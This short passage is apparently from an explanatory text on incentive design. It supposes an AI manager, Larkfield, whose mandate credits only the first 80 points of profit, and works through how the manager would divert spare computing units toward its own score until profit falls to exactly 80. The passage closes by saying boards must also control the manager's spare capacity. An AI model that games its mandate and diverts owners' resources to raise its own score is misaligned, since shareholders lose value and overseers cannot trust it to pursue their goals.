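Suppose Larkfield's mandate gave the manager credit for only the first 80 points of profit. The manager would then divert 20 units instead of 10. At 10 units, profit is 90 points, so the manager can divert more without losing any credit. It stops at 20, where profit is exactly 80, because each further unit would reduce credited profit by a full point and add only two thirds of a point to the score.

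A board that caps an AI manager's profit therefore has to control the manager's spare computing capacity too. The board could buy less computing, or rent out what the manager doesn't need and pay the income to shareholders.
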